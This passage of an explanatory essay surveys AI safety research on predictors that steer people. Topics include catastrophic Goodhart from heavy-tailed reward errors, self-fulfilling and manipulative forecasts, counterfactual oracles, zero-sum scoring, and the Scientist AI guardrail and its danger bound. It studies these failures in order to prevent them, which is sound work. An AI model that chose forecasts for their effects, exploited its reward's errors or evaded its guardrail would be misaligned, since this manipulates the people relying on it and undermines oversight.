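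### World models in agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. The paper assumes that the environment has finitely many states, with fixed probabilities of moving between them, and that the agent sees the current state completely and can get from any state to any other. The agent must choose deterministically among at least two actions. It must also be competent enough that, for every goal made of up to n successive sub-goals, it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent.

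They show how to extract the environment's probabilities from such an agent's choices. In the campaign's case, a questioner could ask the agent to show message A to 100 undecided visitors and to commit at the start to one of two goals: winning at most k agreements, or winning more than k. As k rises, a competent agent switches from the second goal to the first at around k = 60, which reveals that A works about 60 per cent of the time.

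If P is the true probability of some transition, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

This guarantee is loose for small n. With δ = 0.1, a questioner is guaranteed to be able to tell a 60 per cent message from a 65 per cent one only if the agent can handle goals with more than 800 sub-goals. The guarantee tightens much faster for nearly optimal agents. In simulations with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

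The result is about what an agent's choices encode, and Richens and colleagues say that it doesn't show how the agent uses that information. Under the result, a competent agent also may not know about rare transitions. For example, it might do well at almost every task involving people without learning that one unusual phrase makes a reviewer approve anything.

They also prove that nobody can extract such probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach in a single step. If the goal is to get agreement on the next step, that agent still has to show B instead of A, so it needs to know which message works better, but not how well either works. Steering people can therefore require less knowledge than forecasting their behavior accurately.

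People are harder to observe than the states in this theorem, because nobody can read their beliefs directly. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) covers states that are partly hidden. It also drops two other assumptions, so the agent may choose at random and need only do well on average over a set of test goals. When the agent sees the full state, its choices still reveal approximately what its actions cause, though not the answers to counterfactual questions. When part of the state is hidden, its choices no longer reveal the underlying probabilities, but the agent must still remember enough to distinguish histories that lead to clearly different outcomes on the tests. A sales agent that does well with many kinds of customer would have to keep track of whatever in the conversation predicts how the current customer will respond. Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this type can show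 that an agent must learn distinctions its tasks never test.

### What search does to a predictor's errors

Even a predictor with the right causal structure makes errors. Let V be a draft's true effect on the panel's mark, compared with the average draft, and let X be the predictor's error, so that the forecast is U = V + X. A draft can have a high U because it is good at winning marks or because the predictor overrates it, so the drafts that a search keeps are overrated on average. How much this matters as the search becomes more intensive depends on how often very large errors occur.

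Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish light-tailed from heavy-tailed errors. The chance of a light-tailed error shrinks at least exponentially with its size, as with the normal distribution. The chance of a heavy-tailed error shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so enormous errors still occur occasionally. In their paper V is the real value of an AI system's output, U is a learned reward and X is the error, U − V, but the mathematics applies equally to a mark and its forecast. They prove that if V and X are independent, V has no upper limit and X has light enough tails, the average V of the drafts with U above a threshold rises without limit as the threshold rises. If X is heavy-tailed and V has much lighter tails, the average V eventually falls back to that of an unselected draft. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that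 a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose, for example, that V is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and that the errors have a variance of three in both columns. The errors are normal in the first column, while in the second they follow a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

| Forecast at least this far above average | Average true effect, normal errors | Average true effect, heavy-tailed errors |
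|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 4 points | 1.19 | 0.77 |
| 6 points | 1.64 | 0.52 |
| 10 points | 2.59 | 0.30 |
| 20 points | 5.05 | 0.15 |

When a writer searches through only a few drafts, the predictor with heavy-tailed errors is a better guide than the one with normal errors. When the writer searches through many, it is nearly useless, because useless drafts with high forecasts are not hard to find. About one draft in 7,000 gets a forecast of 20 points or more from this predictor, almost always because of an extreme error. With normal errors, a writer would never see such a forecast in practice.

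Light tails alone don't guarantee that search keeps working. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which V is normal with a standard deviation of one. The predictor is exactly right about every draft with V above 1 or below −1. For the drafts in between, its errors are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of two. Nearly all forecasts above a high enough threshold belong to ordinary drafts that the predictor has overrated, because errors of that size are more common than true effects of that size. The average V above the threshold falls to zero, even though no error is heavy-tailed.

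When developers train a language model against a learned reward, they often try to limit this problem by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail if the reward has heavy-tailed errors. A model could behave normally nearly all the time but very rarely produce an output with an extremely high score. Its average reward would be huge and the penalty tiny, but its outputs would be no better than before.

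Kwa and colleagues also checked whether the scores from two open reward models were heavy-tailed. They scored tens of thousands of token sequences, some random and some written by a language model, and ran a separate search for sequences with especially high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. This is only indirect evidence about the errors, because they could see the scores but not the true values, and could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Other experiments have found that true quality can fall as one searches harder for high scores. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and quality aren't independent, so outputs that exploit the predictor are also worse.

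### What better predictors change

Greater accuracy on the same kind of record does not narrow the causal gap. The forecaster in the campaign example predicted its records perfectly and still selected the wrong message. Closing the gap takes more varied training, with experiments, changes in who sees what, and tasks that penalize a system for mistaking a correlate for a cause. Developers have ordinary reasons to want this variety, since a forecaster that fails whenever circumstances change is not very useful. They could try to keep causal information out of a predictor by training it only on observational records. This might work for a small program like the campaign's, but a language model's training data also includes published reports of experiments on people, which describe what the researchers changed and what happened next.

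A search can go through more drafts before it fails if the forecasting errors are smaller. In the heavy-tailed example, halving every error makes forecasts of 20 points or more about eight times rarer. An unlimited search would still end up with useless drafts, but real searches are finite, and a writer could stop earlier or test the best few drafts on real readers. The readers' answers would expose some of the rare, large errors and give experimental evidence of what works.

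A system that predicts people poorly is a poor tool for steering them, partly because it misjudges what would influence them. This is an unintended safeguard, and it weakens as developers make their systems more capable. It also hinders honest influence as well as manipulation. The same errors that make a manipulative message fail can lead a health agency to choose the less effective of two honest leaflets.

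## Short-sighted training and predictions that make themselves true

In the cases discussed so far, steering people required someone to search a predictor for inputs that people would approve. But people also read forecasts and act on them, so a predictor can change what they do even if nobody searches it. If training rewards accuracy, and announcing a forecast can help make it accurate, a system might learn to steer people without anyone adding a planner. Short-sighted, or myopic, training gives no credit for a forecast's later effects, which seems to prevent this, but how well it does so depends on how training turns a forecast's success into changes in the system.

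### A text predictor that affects what it reads next

In self-supervised learning, developers hide parts of a file and train a system to fill them in. Language models learn this way by predicting the next word of a document. If the developers collected the documents beforehand, the system's predictions don't affect the documents it is trained on. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, Byrnes (2019) asks what happens in an interactive environment, where the system's inputs depend on its own earlier outputs or internal states. He labels the argument brainstorming.

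His main example is a system that helps engineers design solar cells. They ask it to name a promising material that few people have explored, then feed it journal articles about that material so that it can answer harder questions later. Suppose the choice is between pyrite and hematite, and articles about pyrite are mostly confusing while those about hematite are clear. Predicting the next word well often requires considering where the whole text is going, just as choosing between "a" and "an" requires knowing the word that follows. This system has learned that an article about the named material comes next, so it may compare two long continuations, find the hematite one more coherent, and answer "hematite". The engineers wanted its best guess about materials, but the answer partly reflects the text predicted to follow it.

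The interaction can also be accidental. A system might come to predict that printing a plea for help would make its operators type a long row of zeros. The plea is an unlikely way to complete a sentence about European law, but the zeros would be easy to predict, so the system could rate the whole sequence as more probable than an ordinary completion about corn subsidies.

A reader who posts as interstice replied that a consistent predictor wouldn't make the first mistake. Suppose the system gives pyrite a 60 per cent chance and hematite 40. Pyrite could be followed by any of 1,000 equally likely articles, but hematite by only 100, because clear articles are easier to guess. Each pyrite article then has a probability of 0.0006 and each hematite article 0.004. A system that searches for the single most probable text will choose hematite. A system that predicts one word at a time will favour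 pyrite, because the pyrite articles together have a 60 per cent chance.

Interstice also argued that ordinary training wouldn't reward the plea for help. Gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts a network slightly after each guess to make what actually came next more likely. If the network predicts the plea and the document continues with corn subsidies, the adjustment makes the plea less likely. The procedure doesn't reward a guess for making later predictions easier.

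Byrnes agreed that the hematite answer is illogical, and he had made the same argument about gradient descent a few weeks earlier. He responded that steering could be a side effect of habits that training does reward. Looking for patterns everywhere helps a system predict, and so does working out what kind of text it is predicting. A system with both habits may notice that its own answers cause what follows. Once it learns that "pyrite" leads to a confusing article, it should raise the probability it gives to seeing a confusing article, but it might instead lower the probability it gives to "pyrite". People often make this kind of mistake when they reject a claim because they find its consequence hard to believe.

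This makes occasional errors plausible, but they are much weaker than a strategy that training reinforces. To steer anyone far, the system would have to err repeatedly in the same direction, and Byrnes was unsure what goal it would be steering toward. He also thought developers could stop a system from learning about deliberate interactions through experience, for instance by fixing the training data in advance or restoring the network to an earlier state before feeding it the articles. He was more worried about a system that works out from general knowledge that it is an AI and that people respond to what AIs write.

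### The Predict-O-Matic

Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) explores similar worries through a story about a machine that predicts whatever its users ask about. An engineer in the story isn't sure whether the machine takes its own influence into account. The machine's internal model doesn't separate its answer to a question from the event it expects, so it has no obvious way to calculate how a different answer would change the event.

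Two days later John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, offered money for a good argument that such a machine would go wrong. He thought its model of the world might include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic, but only as an object like any other. The machine's answer also wouldn't be available to it while it was still computing that answer, so nothing would lead it to search for answers that make themselves true.

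Critics disputed this on two grounds. One was that training favours simple networks, and a network is simpler if it uses the same machinery to predict the world and to represent itself. The other was that if forecasts affect outcomes during training, a network that happens to find self-fulfilling forecasts will be right more often, so training will tend to keep it. The critic who made the second argument agreed that it probably doesn't apply to a network that developers train only on fixed records and then freeze. In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, John_Maxwell allowed that a machine with only a rough picture of itself could still produce such forecasts if it believed in very accurate predictors. For example, if it had noticed that gloomy forecasts from a certain grey box usually come true, it might issue another gloomy forecast without knowing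 that it was the box.

Repeated use can have the same result even if the machine doesn't search for self-fulfilling forecasts. A man might often ask the machine what he will do next week and tend to follow its answer. The first forecasts describe his habits, and following them makes his behaviour a little more regular. The machine learns the more regular pattern, and its next forecasts work better as suggestions. After a year he may have a routine that neither he nor the machine's developers chose, although the machine has only learned from his most recent behaviour.

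### Forecasts that come true once announced

Let f(p) be the chance of an event after someone announces the forecast p. A self-fulfilling forecast is a fixed point of f, meaning that f(p) = p.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that nobody could correctly predict social events in public, because people would react to the prediction. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in 1954, as did Herbert Simon. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, credits them with showing that a correct public prediction exists if people's reaction has no sudden jumps. They used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For a single probability, let f(p) be the event's probability once p is announced. If f has no jumps, f(p) must equal p for some p, because f(0) can't be below 0 and f(1) can't be above 1.

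More than one forecast may be able to make itself true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while its readers decide whether to withdraw their money. They choose a reaction function under which forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would all come true. Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks and sets each new forecast to the rate of runs that followed the last one. If it starts at 55 per cent, the forecast falls to about 14 per cent after a dozen rounds and keeps approaching 10. If it starts at 65, it rises to about 86 and approaches 90. A ten-point difference in the first forecast therefore determines whether most of the banks survive.

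Selection by score is a stronger pressure than this drift, because it favours some fixed points over others. Suppose the funder begins showing the panel each forecast before the vote. For one group of proposals, announcing 0.6 leads the panel to approve 60 per cent, and announcing 0.95 leads it to approve 95 per cent. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Log loss, which developers also use to train language models, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The expected losses are:

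- for 0.6: −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673
- for 0.95: −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.199

If the funder's developers try several versions of the predictor and keep the one with the lowest loss, they will keep the one that announces 0.95, even though nobody asked for more approvals. If announcing 0.05 also made itself true, it would score just as well, so selection favors predictable outcomes, whether or not they suit the applicants. Training the predictor to ignore later rewards, the usual sense of myopia, doesn't help, because it makes only one forecast and gets one score, and that score depends on how the forecast affected the panel.

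Gradient descent would behave differently if it treated each outcome as given. A predictor that announces 0.6 sees 60 per cent approval and has no reason to change. Whether the score can pull it toward 0.95 depends on whether something compares the scores of different forecasts with their effects included. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways for this to happen:

- The predictor has learned to search for forecasts that will score well.
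- Something other than gradient descent selects between predictors, such as market competition or population-based training, which copies the best performers from a group (researchers have tested this in simulations).
- A predictor trained on historical data carries its behaviour over to a setting where it has influence.
- Developers build powerful models by some method that doesn't use gradients.

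### When the best score comes from a wrong forecast

Even if only one forecast would come true, a predictor may score better by announcing another. Suppose the panel's approval rate is f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p, where p is the forecast, so raising the forecast by ten points raises approval by four. Only a forecast of 0.6 would come true, and its expected squared error is 0.240. If the predictor announces 0.8, the panel approves 68 per cent and the expected squared error falls to 0.232, the lowest possible, although the forecast is 12 points too high. The exaggerated forecast makes the outcome more certain, which reduces the expected error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

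A strictly proper scoring rule, such as squared error or log loss, rewards only the forecaster's true belief, provided that the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when forecasts do have influence, every such rule fails in some cases. Under mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it rules out some outcome entirely. For squared error with two outcomes, the gap between the forecast and the true probability is at most the panel's sensitivity times the forecast's distance from 50 per cent. In the example, that limit is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which equals the actual gap. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions, the average gap was 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the forecast and true probabilities. These are toy reactions, and real readers may respond much less.

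The damage can be serious when people act on a threshold. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent risk without the extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. No forecast can be right for these patients, because a forecast of 90 per cent triggers the care, which lowers the risk to 20, while a forecast of 20 per cent means they go without it and the risk is 90. A predictor that learns from each result will alternate between forecasts above and below the threshold. One that finds the best-scoring forecast will predict exactly 70 per cent, the closest it can get to 90 without triggering the care, and most of these patients will die without it.

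### Hiding some of the answers

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if nobody would read it. A separate mechanism occasionally erases the answer before users see it, and only those occasions count toward the oracle's score. The funder could let the predictor make a forecast for every proposal, then hide one in twenty at random and train only on the hidden ones. A forecast that nobody sees can't influence the panel, so announcing 0.95 would no longer improve the predictor's score.

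*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) explains why this should also work for the forecasts that people read. The oracle can't predict which answers will be hidden, so it can't behave well only on those.

The forecast then describes a world in which nobody saw it, which can be an advantage. In the hospital, a patient whose forecast stays hidden gets no extra care, so the oracle learns to forecast a 90 per cent risk. When staff see that forecast, they give the extra care and the risk falls to 20 per cent. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the general point that people want warnings to prove false because they acted on them. But the patients whose forecasts stay hidden go without the extra care. The same paper describes a variant in which the forecast is erased only in the system's internal model of the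 world. No real forecasts have to be hidden, but they are then only as good as the model's representation of what people do without them.

Heitzig objects that a person who asks a question and reads the answer is never in the situation the counterfactual oracle describes. Someone who wants to know whether a plan will succeed after its backers have read the forecast gets an answer to a different question. Two funders who use such oracles could also undo the protection. If they hide their forecasts at different times, the panels whose votes train one oracle may still be reading the other's forecasts. The oracles could then learn from each other's influence, unless the funders hid their forecasts at the same time.

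Dai lists other problems that erasure doesn't solve. An oracle may adapt badly, even dangerously, when circumstances change. If it predicts that a hostile party will take control of its training signal, it may give answers that suit that party. Training may also produce a network that optimises for something other than accuracy on the current question. For example, it could also optimise for accuracy on later questions, but Dai and a commenter both doubted that gradient descent would favour this, because gradient descent pushes against anything that makes the current answer worse.

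Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can transmit only a limited amount of information. It can't write a persuasive essay, but this doesn't solve the panel's problem, because choosing between announcing 0.6 and 0.95 takes only one bit.

### Changing how forecasters earn their scores

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a suitable scoring rule can bring the best forecast as close to the truth as one likes when there are two outcomes, such as approval and rejection, and a known limit on how strongly people react. The rule must penalise errors much more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and this difference grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. A human forecaster might earn millions for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half, and a network trained with such a rule might predict poorly where the penalties were small. If there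 are several fixed points, the rule still favours the highest or the lowest of them. For three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

Changing the training procedure is easier than changing the scoring rule. Developers can hold the latest outcomes fixed, fit the next forecast to them, announce it and repeat. In the panel example, starting from 0.8, this gives 0.68, then 0.632 and 0.613, and approaches 0.6. Under suitable conditions such procedures lead to honest forecasts. Where there are several fixed points, as in the bank example, the one reached depends on accidents such as the first forecast, and no part of the system selects a fixed point because it scores well. This is the form of short-sightedness that matters for self-fulfilling forecasts, because training doesn't reward a forecast for changing the outcome. The forecasts can still drift to a bad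 fixed point, and they may never settle if small changes in the forecast make people's reactions jump, as in the hospital example.

Hudson's remedy starts with a separate forecast for each action the reader might take. In the hospital, the accurate forecasts of the risk are 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. But a single predictor can get a lower expected loss by giving a false forecast. If it puts the risk with care above 90 per cent, the hospital withholds the care, nobody tests that forecast, and the predictor's expected log loss is 0.325. With accurate forecasts, the hospital would give the care and the expected loss would be 0.500. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with one predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the reader takes the best action.

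Hudson therefore uses two predictors and rewards each by its own score minus the other's. Making the world more predictable raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains from it. If one predictor falsely claims a 95 per cent risk with care, the other can report the true 20 per cent, and a hospital that acts on the more favourable report for each option will give the care. The first predictor's expected loss is then 2.41 and the second's is 0.50. Hudson proves that with at least two such predictors, the reader takes the best action in every equilibrium, meaning every set of forecasts that no predictor could improve on alone. He also proves that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this type achieve this, so developers are unlikely to create incentives for honesty by accident.

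Hudson tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a simulated decision-maker used the predictors' reports to choose an action. Training rewarded the predictors for influencing the choice, to make the incentive to manipulate as direct as possible. Under ordinary scoring, the networks became very accurate about the actions they steered the decision-maker toward but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's gains levelled off early. Under zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision-maker did better. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a network had already learned. When it used two slightly different forecasts from one network, it removed the manipulation faster and more completely than training in which forecasts had no influence.

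The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities, and Hudson hasn't tested the method outside the toy environment. The reader also has to describe the available actions in enough detail. For example, if a diner asks only about restaurants, a predictor can still influence which dish they order.

### Reporting a range

Heitzig thinks it is fine for forecasts to influence people, since people ask for them as guidance. But he wants to stop the oracle from choosing among several self-fulfilling answers. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. A forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would be accurate if the oracle gave it, so any rule for picking one would partly decide the company's future.

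His oracle reports a set of probabilities instead. A reader might act on the whole set or only part of it. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result from these responses, and the oracle reports the smallest such set. A theorem about ordered sets guarantees that a smallest one exists. If the oracle may report only intervals, and people's reactions meet simple conditions, one end of the interval is the chance of success with no forecast and the other is the fixed point that repeated announcements would reach from there. If the startup's chance with no forecast is 0.4, the interval is 0.1 to 0.4.

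That interval leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, which would also come true if the oracle announced them. A second version includes every fixed point, but its interval is then 0.1 to 0.9, which is too wide to be much use to the founder. Someone has to choose between the versions in advance. Heitzig also leaves open how an oracle could learn people's reactions to answers it never gives, since only the answer it announces has an observable result.

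Several of these methods are easy to compare using the panel example. Suppose the panel approves 55 per cent of proposals when it sees no forecast, and reacts to forecasts as before.

| Method | Announced forecast | Approval rate that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected squared error, effects included | 80% | 68% |
| Counterfactual oracle | 55% | 58% |
| Repeated retraining on the latest outcomes | 60% | 60% |
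| Heitzig's interval | 55–60% | 58–60% |

Scientist AI is a proposed predictor with no goals of its own. Heitzig suggests using his rule to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts in that system, a step where designers would otherwise rely on human judgement.

### Assuming that nobody will react

Another approach, proposed by alignment researchers, is a decision rule called LCDT. A system following it chooses actions by their effects but assumes that its choice can't affect any other agent. It still uses its model of people to predict their behavior, based on its prior guess about what it will do. A forecaster following this rule would have no reason to announce 0.95 to win over the panel, because it would assume the announcement couldn't change the panel's vote. It might still announce 0.95 if it had expected to do so all along, so the rule doesn't determine which fixed point the forecaster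 announces.

The rule depends on a reliable way to identify agents. A system that counted the panel members as agents but not the funder's automated sorting program could still plan to influence the program. A system that followed the rule would also be a poor assistant for any task that requires anticipating a reply. And developers would have to train a network that actually reasons this way. In the discussion of his essay, Dai concluded that a counterfactual oracle similarly needs a network that reasons as if it had no influence over its training data, and he called this a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to produce.

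### What myopia leaves in the predictor

All these remedies change what training rewards the predictor for doing, but they leave it able to predict people. The funder can hide forecasts from the panel and train the predictor only on the cases where the forecast was hidden. This stops the forecasts from influencing the panel, but the predictor still learns which proposals the panel approves. A writer can therefore use it to search for a draft the panel will approve, and the panel will read that draft even though it never sees the forecast.

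Some of the remedies require the predictor to learn more about how forecasts influence people. It has to estimate how people would react to each possible announcement in order to calculate in advance which forecasts would stay accurate once announced, or to work out Heitzig's interval. Retraining needs only the latest outcomes, so it avoids this. But if the funder's predictor does learn these reactions, an official who wants more approvals can find the self-fulfilling forecasts, 0.6 and 0.95, and publish 0.95, which would come true even if the predictor's training were completely myopic.

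## Proposals for a predictor that plans nothing

In the funder's case, the predictor doesn't influence anyone until a writer searches its predictions. Some researchers therefore want to build very capable systems that predict but don't plan.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI safety researchers had neglected this option. He contrasted an agent, which acts on its conclusions, with a tool, which only shows them to its user. A map service, for example, works out the best route to the airport but leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on risks from AI, replied that a driver can easily check a route, but a tool for much harder problems would have to search through a vast number of plans, and its user couldn't check the one it chose. In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued that users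 would have reason to turn tools into agents anyway, because a system that acts at once outperforms one that waits for a person to read its advice. A trading firm, for example, loses money while someone decides whether to follow a forecast. Branwen added that a system that chooses its own experiments learns faster.

A system that only estimates probabilities avoids part of Yudkowsky's objection because it doesn't rank plans. Branwen's objection still applies, since anyone can build a planner that uses the system's predictions.

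Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design of one such system, Scientist AI. They distinguish predicting what agents will do from choosing predictions for their effects. Their predictor may forecast people's lies and plans, and even the effects of its own answers, but its training gives it no stake in any of them, which they call being disinterested.

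### Separating claims from facts

Language models learn from text in which people argue, flatter and pursue their own interests. Bengio and colleagues think that models trained to imitate this text may also pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, and that rewarding models for answers that people like adds to the problem.

Scientist AI would learn from much of the same text, but only after a program had turned it into statements that are either true or false. The program would mark each statement as a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act records that someone said something, with the source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would enter the data only as a record that the society made this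 claim in 2025, which is true whether or not the claim is.

The predictor then has to explain why people said what they did. Whenever someone claims X, training must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. A second learned component, the Explainer, proposes other explanations, and the predictor estimates how likely each is.

Suppose half of all proposals have sound methods, and reviewers call 80 per cent of sound methods and 60 per cent of unsound ones sound. If three reviewers independently call a proposal's method sound, the chance that it is sound rises to 70 per cent. If a replication then fails, which happens with 20 per cent of sound methods and 70 per cent of unsound ones, the chance falls to 40 per cent. But a fourth reviewer who hasn't heard about the replication still has a 68 per cent chance of calling the method sound. The predictor can report 40 per cent to a user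 who asks whether the method is sound, or 68 per cent to one who asks whether the reviewer will call it sound.

If developers reward a writing system for the praise it is predicted to receive, it only has to please reviewers. Rewarding it for the method's estimated soundness would instead require it to improve the method or find a weakness in the estimate. This difference matters for oversight, and it also helps with the human simulator, which reports what people would believe instead of what is true.

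For this to work, the predictor needs evidence beyond people's verdicts, such as replication results. It must also give "the method is sound" the same meaning its users do. Bengio and colleagues argue that it probably will, because one underlying fact can explain many people's statements more simply than separate explanations can. They present this as a premise to be tested by experiments. They acknowledge that the network could contain knowledge it can't express in words, so they claim to solve only part of the problem of eliciting a model's knowledge. They specify what the program that sorts claims from facts must do, but not how to build it.

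### A target set by prior and data

Before training, the developers choose a prior P₀, which gives the plausibility of each possible causal model of the world before any evidence. They also fix a dataset D of n statements. Bayes' rule then gives one answer to every question the predictor may face:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

Here y is the statement and x is the context. Training pushes the predictor's estimate Q(y | x) toward Pₙ(y | x), and the training loss reaches zero only if the two match on every question. No computer can calculate Pₙ exactly for a model of the whole world, so a real predictor would only approximate it.

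Bengio and colleagues call Pₙ honest because only the prior and the data determine it. It can still be wrong if the data are thin or misleading. But nobody's preference about what happens after an answer is given can change Pₙ, assuming, as the argument does, that nobody built such a preference into the prior or chose the data to serve it.

The predictor predicts how readers will react to a forecast. A user can ask how likely the panel is to approve a proposal if the funder announces a probability of 0.95, and the predictor treats the announcement as an intervention. If several announcements would come true, a program outside the predictor chooses between them using explicit rules that people can inspect. Heitzig's interval would handle this step.

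### Training that ignores consequences

A fixed target doesn't determine how developers choose between imperfect predictors. For example, the funder's developers could still pick the version that announces 0.95 because its public forecasts score best.

Consequence-invariant training forbids rewarding, penalising, ranking or selecting a predictor, in any part of training, because of what its released answers cause, are likely to cause or ought to cause. The rule applies to the choice between saved versions of a network as well as to each update of its weights. It also forbids selecting for good consequences, since a predictor selected to bring about good outcomes would be steering too.

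Developers may still record what happened after a release and add it to later training data. Successive versions of the predictor could therefore drift, like the newspaper's forecasts of bank runs, even though nobody selected any version for its influence.

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. If futures share the same past and the prior treats them as interchangeable, training must work the same way when they are swapped. In a simplified form of their example, a marker starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right each round. The released forecast sets the chance of a step to the right, between 25 and 75 per cent, so any forecast in that range comes true.

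A predictor that steered the marker toward +10 could announce 75 per cent whenever the marker was below +10 and 25 per cent whenever it was above, and its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated. But swapping left and right would turn it into a predictor that steered toward −10. A predictor that the swap leaves unchanged must push left at −5 as hard as it pushes right at +5, so it can't bring the marker to +10 from both sides.

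The symmetry requirement doesn't rule out a predictor that always pulls the marker back to zero, because that pull is the same on both sides. It also doesn't help much where outcomes aren't interchangeable. For example, given the past, either approval or rejection of a proposal is usually more likely than the other, so swapping them would change the probabilities. Bengio and colleagues say that the requirement is strong and hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and that they haven't fully worked out how it relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

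### Code that can withhold an answer

An honest answer can do harm, so Bengio and colleagues put ordinary code, which they call the scaffold, around the predictor to decide what to release. The scaffold uses the predictor as a guardrail, a check that can block an answer.

The designers describe a harmful event H in words. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold gets two probabilities of H from the predictor, one if the answer is released and one if it is withheld. It converts each probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold α.

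Suppose α is 0.5 and the chance of H is 1 per cent if the scaffold gives no answer. The scaffold withholds an answer that would raise the chance to 3 per cent, because that increases the log-odds by 1.12. It releases an answer that would raise the chance to 1.2 per cent, because that increases the log-odds by only 0.18. But if it releases ten such answers and their effects on the log-odds add up, the chance of H rises to about 6 per cent.

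Bengio and colleagues must therefore also assume that the whole series of released answers would be safe enough if the predictor matched Pₙ exactly. Anyone who deployed the system would have to justify that assumption for the particular harm and setting, perhaps by giving the scaffold a total risk budget. The method also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but in the hospital example, withholding a forecast could mean that a patient misses the extra care.

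### The bound on dangerous predictors

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so it fails if the predictor underestimates them. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit compared with releasing nothing. They measure the increase with Pₙ, not with the predictor's own estimates. Their main theorem limits how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor:

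chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both factors depend on sorting predictors into narrow bands by training loss, so that predictors in the same band are about equally far from Pₙ overall.

- **R_shell** describes networks before training, when their weights are random. Some fraction of the networks in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions.
- **C_bad** describes what training does. It is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction of any band.

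The proof is that every trained predictor falls into some band, and the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell. The average over all the bands therefore can't be higher.

With invented values, the bound looks like this:

| C_bad | Bound if R_shell is one in a billion | Bound if R_shell is one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 |
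| 1,000 | 1 in a million | no guarantee |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | no guarantee |
| 1,000,000,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many errors that fit together. In their example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could cause severe harm only by gradually influencing 100 users, and the predictor would have to misjudge 100 turns for each user. If each error occurred in one predictor in a hundred, independently of the others, the fraction of predictors that made all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They give this number only for a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

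Real errors could be far from independent because the same weights produce every answer. One flaw, such as underrating harms that build up slowly, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a hundred had this flaw, R_shell would be at least 0.01, and the bound would guarantee nothing if training could make dangerous predictors 100 times more common. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their appendix, saying that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors barely affect the loss.

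They expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points toward dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident. For example, if the data contain few records of slow harms, networks that ignore such harms may be easier to find than networks that don't.

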